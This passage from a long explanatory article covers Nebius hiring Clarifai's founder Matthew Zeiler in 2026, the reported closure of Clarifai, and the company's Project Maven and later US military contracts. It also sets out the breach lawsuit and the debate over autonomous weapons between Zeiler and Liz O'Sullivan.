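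Nebius wanted both Eigen AI and Clarifai for Token Factory, its service for inference, or running trained models. It explained why in *The AI cloud will be won at the software layer*, published the day after the announcement. Training a model is a large job that ends, whereas inference continues for as long as people use the model, and Nebius expects it to keep growing. Eigen AI works on the model itself, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits so that it needs less memory. Clarifai's software manages the system around the model, assigning each request to a machine and keeping the service reliable. Nebius also valued Clarifai's experience of running models on customers' own premises and on machines cut off from the internet, which dates back to its 2017 and 2018 products.

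In his post, Zeiler wrote that he made the move because Nebius has the hardware Clarifai lacked. He said Nebius designs its own servers, so the two teams could develop hardware and software together. He also liked that Nebius had asked for the people as well as the technology. He did not discuss Clarifai's finances or whether he had looked for a buyer for the whole company.

His new job is in research, where he began. He is to lead work in four areas:

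- **Agentic reasoning:** models that plan and carry out tasks in many steps, using both text and images.
- **World models:** models that predict how an environment will change.
- **Token efficiency:** getting equally good results while processing fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.
- **Long-term memory:** keeping useful information from one session to the next.

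Zeiler called this team a "dedicated new research unit", but Nebius wrote that he would lead its existing research organisation, which publishes at major conferences and maintains SWE-rebench, a set of software engineering tests for AI.

### The reported closure

Clarifai's remaining customers may have had little time to find a replacement. Raidová wrote on 25 May 2026 that Clarifai would shut down all its services on 17 July. By her account, new sign-ups had closed on 19 May and new payments would end on 17 June.

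Her page is an advertisement for a rival, and it wrongly describes Nebius as acquiring Clarifai's whole portfolio. But the dates are specific, and the first is the day Zeiler posted about the agreement. His post thanks Clarifai's customers and does not mention a shutdown.

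## What did Clarifai do for the US military, and how did Zeiler defend it?

In the summer of 2017 Clarifai joined Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that initially used AI to find objects in drone video. The contract divided Clarifai's staff and became public a year later, when a former employee described it to Wired. Zeiler defended the work as a way to save lives. In 2019 he said he expected Clarifai's technology to end up in autonomous weapons.

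### Clarifai's part in Project Maven

The Pentagon created Maven in April 2017. Its first task was computer vision for drones in the campaign against the Islamic State group, according to NPR's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*. This kind of work depends on object detection, which locates each object as well as naming it. Vehicles and buildings look different from above than in ordinary photographs, so a contractor usually has to train its models on labelled aerial images. The software can then flag objects in each video frame for an analyst to check.

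Few details of Clarifai's part are public. Maldonado (2019) reported in *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* that the company was developing tools for aerial photography and object detection. According to Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy* (2018), about ten people worked on the contract. Zeiler offered them financial incentives and warned that they might have to work through holidays. At first they worked in a windowless room with covered glass doors.

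Amy Liu, the former employee who spoke to Wired, said the contract was worth $7 million for six months. Clarifai would not comment on the figure. The Pentagon allocated $16 million to all of Maven for fiscal 2018, so if Liu was right, Clarifai was probably one of the larger contractors. Three people familiar with the project told Bloomberg that it was much bigger than any of Clarifai's commercial deals.

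Clarifai's sales were slow in 2017, and it lost its vice presidents of product, engineering and research. One former employee called the Maven contract a lifeline. Zeiler disputed that and said the company had no cash flow problems. He described the contract as a tryout with the Defense Department and said government work could grow faster than commercial work.

A few years earlier, Clarifai's staff had discussed working with the military and with pornography companies that wanted software to classify their videos. Three people who knew of the discussion said the company had decided to avoid both. Zeiler agreed that early discussions took place but said he had never ruled out working with the military.

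### The server breach and the lawsuit

Liu, a marketing executive who worked on Maven, sued Clarifai after losing her job. She alleged that the company fired her for insisting that it report a compromised server to the Pentagon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Clarifai Tries to Clear Up News of Compromised Server*. In June 2018 she also filed a complaint with the Defense Department about the breach.

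Wired published her allegations on 12 June. According to Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached* (2018), the lawsuit said that Clarifai learned in November 2017 that a Russian source had breached one of its servers. Wired had also seen an incident report that said the attackers could have compromised all of Clarifai's code and much of its customer data.

Zeiler at first refused to confirm to Wired that Clarifai was working on Maven. The next day he confirmed it in a Clarifai blog post, *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018), which also gave his account of the breach. He wrote that an "untargeted bot" had got onto an isolated research server, and that an independent security firm had found that it did not access any data, algorithms or code. He added that customers' systems ran on separate infrastructure and that government customers did not use Clarifai's infrastructure.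 He said the company had told its customers and the relevant Defense Department team about the breach.

The two sides agree that something got into a Clarifai server in the autumn of 2017, but disagree about who was behind it and how much harm it did. The incident report described what the attackers could have reached, so a later investigation might still have found that they took nothing. But Zeiler did not name the security firm or publish its findings.

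He also did not say when Clarifai told the Pentagon. He wrote that the company notified customers after a full assessment, which leaves open whether Liu had pressed for an earlier report. The post did not mention her dismissal. Later in 2018 Liu declined to speak to Bloomberg, saying she had reached a settlement that barred interviews. Her claims therefore probably never went to trial.

The report of a breach came after Google had decided not to renew its Maven contract. Several thousand Google employees had demanded that the company stop the work. Axios warned that the Pentagon might now have to rely on smaller companies with weaker security.

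### Zeiler's argument and the replies to it

Most of the post was about the breach and the treatment of staff, but Zeiler also argued that the work itself was right. He wrote that Maven fitted Clarifai's mission, "to accelerate the progress of humanity with continually improving AI", because the company's goal in the project was to save the lives of soldiers and civilians.

The argument depends on whether Maven would save lives, and Zeiler gave no evidence in the post that it would. He told NPR in 2019 that better software would help American soldiers carry out their missions accurately, and that more accurate weapons would kill fewer civilians. He accepted that the target might be a person but said it would often be an empty weapons store or a bridge.

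His best-known critic was Liz O'Sullivan, Clarifai's director of customer solutions, who resigned in January 2019. In the ACLU's *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019), she wrote that recognition software always makes some errors, that it often does worse on people with darker skin, and that a case of mistaken identity could kill someone. In NBC's *The killer robots are coming. Here's our best shot at stopping them*, she rejected a claim she had heard from American delegates at the United Nations that automated warfare could be safe and reliable.

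O'Sullivan also argued that governments will find it easier to kill when their own soldiers are not in danger. This is a problem for Zeiler's argument even if the software works well. If it halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, but commanders ordered three times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes would rise by half.

Military leaders have credited Maven with cutting the time it takes to identify and strike targets, according to the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*. Faster targeting could lead to more strikes. The Brennan Center also reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut back on testing major weapons systems and assessing harm to civilians, which makes it harder to tell whether such software saves lives, as Zeiler expected it to.

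Zeiler also said that Clarifai used the same version of its technology for Maven that any developer or business could use. This could be true even though the company was building tools for aerial images, because customers can train their own models on its platform. But the wide availability of a tool does not make every use of it acceptable. O'Sullivan was concerned that a tech worker had no way of knowing whether Maven was only "counting things", as the Pentagon said, or would become a targeting system for autonomous drones. Zeiler later partly conceded this when he said he expected the technology to reach autonomous weapons through other contractors.

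He also wrote that the technology developed for Maven had civilian uses, such as disaster response and search and rescue. O'Sullivan accepted that it was useful in both settings, but this concerned her because the same software could be used to find survivors or targets. When Bloomberg asked about the controversy, Zeiler asked whether the parent of a child kidnapped from a grocery store would want the best technology or tools from the 1970s and 1980s. That example supports police use of image recognition but does little to justify a drone programme. Clarifai could also have sold its software to rescue services without joining Maven.

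Zeiler's last premise was that responsibility, one of Clarifai's core values, meant the company should use its resources in society's best interests, which included America's security. In 2019 he added that countries such as China were already developing autonomous weapons and that the United States needed to do more. O'Sullivan thought this reasoning sounded reasonable at first, but she argued that governments had agreed to condemn chemical and biological weapons and could do the same with autonomous ones. Zeiler was right that refusing to work on the technology would not stop China, but an arms race also carries risks for the United States, which he did not discuss in the post.

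Many of the staff's complaints were about secrecy. In the post, Zeiler said the company had been transparent, telling all employees about a "government initiative" once it finalised the contract and telling everyone on the project what the work was. Two people asked to leave the project, and Clarifai moved them to other work.

Three former employees told Bloomberg that Zeiler did not at first fully explain the project even to those working on it, which they said was unusual at Clarifai. Someone who worked in the closed room told NPR that many colleagues there were not sure what the technology was for. Zeiler replied that the contract required secrecy and that he had briefed everyone he asked to take part before they wrote any code. His own wording suggests that the first announcement to the rest of the staff may not have mentioned the military.

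At least two employees left because they feared military work would take over the company. Zeiler and Sean Alger, whom Clarifai hired in May 2018 to lead government sales, said staff grew more comfortable with Maven as they learned about it. Alger cited an internal poll but gave no figures.

Zeiler ended the post by promising to keep reviewing all of Clarifai's projects against its mission. Later in 2018, partly because of the staffing problems, he opened Neural Net One, a Washington subsidiary with 11 staff that handled only government work. Its planned markets included defence, intelligence, border security and disaster relief. He also said Clarifai had spent several months developing an ethics department.

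### The staff letter and O'Sullivan's resignation

The promise of an ethics department did not satisfy everyone. On the night of 16 January 2019, O'Sullivan sent Zeiler and the whole staff a letter she had been working on for weeks. She wrote on behalf of a group of employees, according to Maldonado.

The letter asked whether Clarifai's technology would go into weapons, and whether the company would tell staff who its customers were and check how those customers used its products. It also asked Zeiler to commit to a series of ethical measures, including signing a public pledge never to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. O'Sullivan had already signed the pledge.

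Zeiler answered at a staff meeting about a week later, and O'Sullivan resigned the next day. The public accounts of the meeting differ in a way that matters:

- **O'Sullivan to NPR:** Zeiler said that Clarifai's technology was likely to end up in weapons, including autonomous ones.
- **O'Sullivan for the ACLU:** he announced that he was "totally willing to sell autonomous weapons technology to our government". She cited a New York Times report of 1 March 2019 about the meeting.
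- **Zeiler to NPR:** "We're not going to be building missiles", but through partnerships with the Defense Department and other contractors, "I do think it will make its way into autonomous weapons."

In both the first and third accounts, Zeiler expected the technology to reach such weapons. The second is the only one in which he offered to sell technology for that purpose. He did not deny O'Sullivan's account when NPR asked him about it, and did not respond to an Associated Press request for comment that August. None of these accounts shows that anyone had put a Clarifai model into an autonomous weapon.

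O'Sullivan defined an autonomous weapon as one that can choose a target from a list of possible targets and attack it without a person approving each kill. Her example was the Israeli Harop drone, which searches for enemy radar signals and dives into their source. She explained that generals want such weapons because they don't need a video link to a pilot. An enemy can jam that link, and even a few seconds' delay can let a target escape.

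She thought the dangers outweighed this advantage. Attackers could hack a drone that accepts outside commands, including a command to shut down. Programmers often cannot explain why a machine learning system produced a particular result, so it might be impossible to explain why the system killed someone. Software can detect a person, but it cannot determine whether the enemy forced that person to help. She also feared that swarms of drones would fight too fast for people to understand or stop.

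Her description of American policy was less accurate. She wrote that it required a person "in the loop" for every decision to kill, although she thought it had a loophole. The wording NPR quoted requires only that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", which could allow a person to supervise a weapon without approving each attack.

Zeiler discussed the dangers of AI more generally in *Advance AI for good*, a short, undated piece for the education company DeepLearning.AI. He called AI the most significant technological advance in decades and wrote that much of the media's attention went to its threats.

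### Later government work

Clarifai kept winning military contracts after O'Sullivan left. In April 2025 it announced a contract with the Air Force Research Laboratory to find and label objects in full motion video, the continuous footage that drones and other aircraft record (Clarifai, 2025). This was meant to reduce how much footage analysts had to examine themselves. The work was similar to Maven's first task eight years earlier.

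The table below also draws on federal award data in HigherGov's *FA864926P0013* (2026), the award listing in Inknowvation's *Region Reduction*, and a press release from Clarifai (2020). All the awards in the table except the 2025 contract are labelled as part of a federal programme for small businesses, which usually pays for a feasibility study in Phase I and development in Phase II.

| Date | Agency | Task | Value |
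|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Air Force | Phase I: spotting possible aircraft defects in images | Unknown |
| April 2021 to February 2022 | National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Phase I: estimating which way a camera was pointing | Unknown |
| April 2022 to July 2023 | National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Phase II: narrowing down where a photograph was taken | Unknown |
| April 2025 | Air Force Research Laboratory | Labelling objects in full motion video | Unknown |
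| March 2026 to December 2027 | Air Force Research Laboratory | Phase II: helping analysts interpret imagery | $1,249,676 |

For the geospatial agency's second contract, Clarifai adapted its commercial products to intelligence work. The agency wanted to identify where ground-level photographs were taken. Training one model to recognise every region would need an enormous number of labelled pictures, so Clarifai proposed combining several models. Classifiers would identify the type of scene, such as a forest or a city street. A similarity search would handle landmarks, which are too numerous for each to have its own category in a classifier. Rules based on experts' knowledge would then combine the clues to narrow the area an analyst had to search.

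Clarifai's first product also consisted of classification and similarity search. According to the proposal, the company could train more classifiers for new needs, such as recognizing hurricane damage or weapons, so the same system could serve both relief work and military intelligence.

The known payments are fairly small, at about $13 million, compared with the $100 million Clarifai raised from investors. Sweetspot's *CLARIFAI, INC*, a directory page based on federal award data, lists six direct awards worth a total of $2,387,229, five from the Air Force and one from Washington Headquarters Services, a Pentagon support agency. Clarifai also received $10,618,334 through two subawards, in which a larger contractor passes part of its government work to another company. Most of the government money therefore came through other contractors, the route Zeiler had described to NPR.

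The true total is probably higher. Sweetspot lists no awards from the geospatial agency and no active contracts, although HigherGov shows the 2026 contract as open. Sweetspot also dates Clarifai's federal registration to February 2019, long after the company joined Maven, so the original contract may be missing too.

Some Maven records are no longer public. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* reports that the deleted records covered roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including a $142 million Maven contract with ECS Federal. A defence official justified the deletion by citing national security exceptions in federal purchasing rules. Without such records, it is difficult to trace what Maven's main contractors paid smaller companies.

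In June 2024 Clarifai (2024) also announced that the Pentagon had rated it "Awardable" in an online marketplace for AI products. The rating made it easier for defence agencies to buy from Clarifai, but it was not a contract.

### After the Nebius agreement

Zeiler went to Nebius in May 2026, but the agreement excluded Clarifai's government contracts. The newest Air Force contract had begun two months earlier and is due to run until 6 December 2027. HigherGov still listed it as open after the agreement, when 14% of its term had passed (around early June). The Air Force had already committed the full amount, and the work needed only an estimated three full-time staff.

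It is unclear who is doing that work now. When Nebius announced the agreement, it did not say who would run the government programmes, and neither did Zeiler in his post a week later. The programmes could have continued after Clarifai's services reportedly closed in July, because the company also installed its software on customers' own machines, including machines on classified networks with no internet connection.
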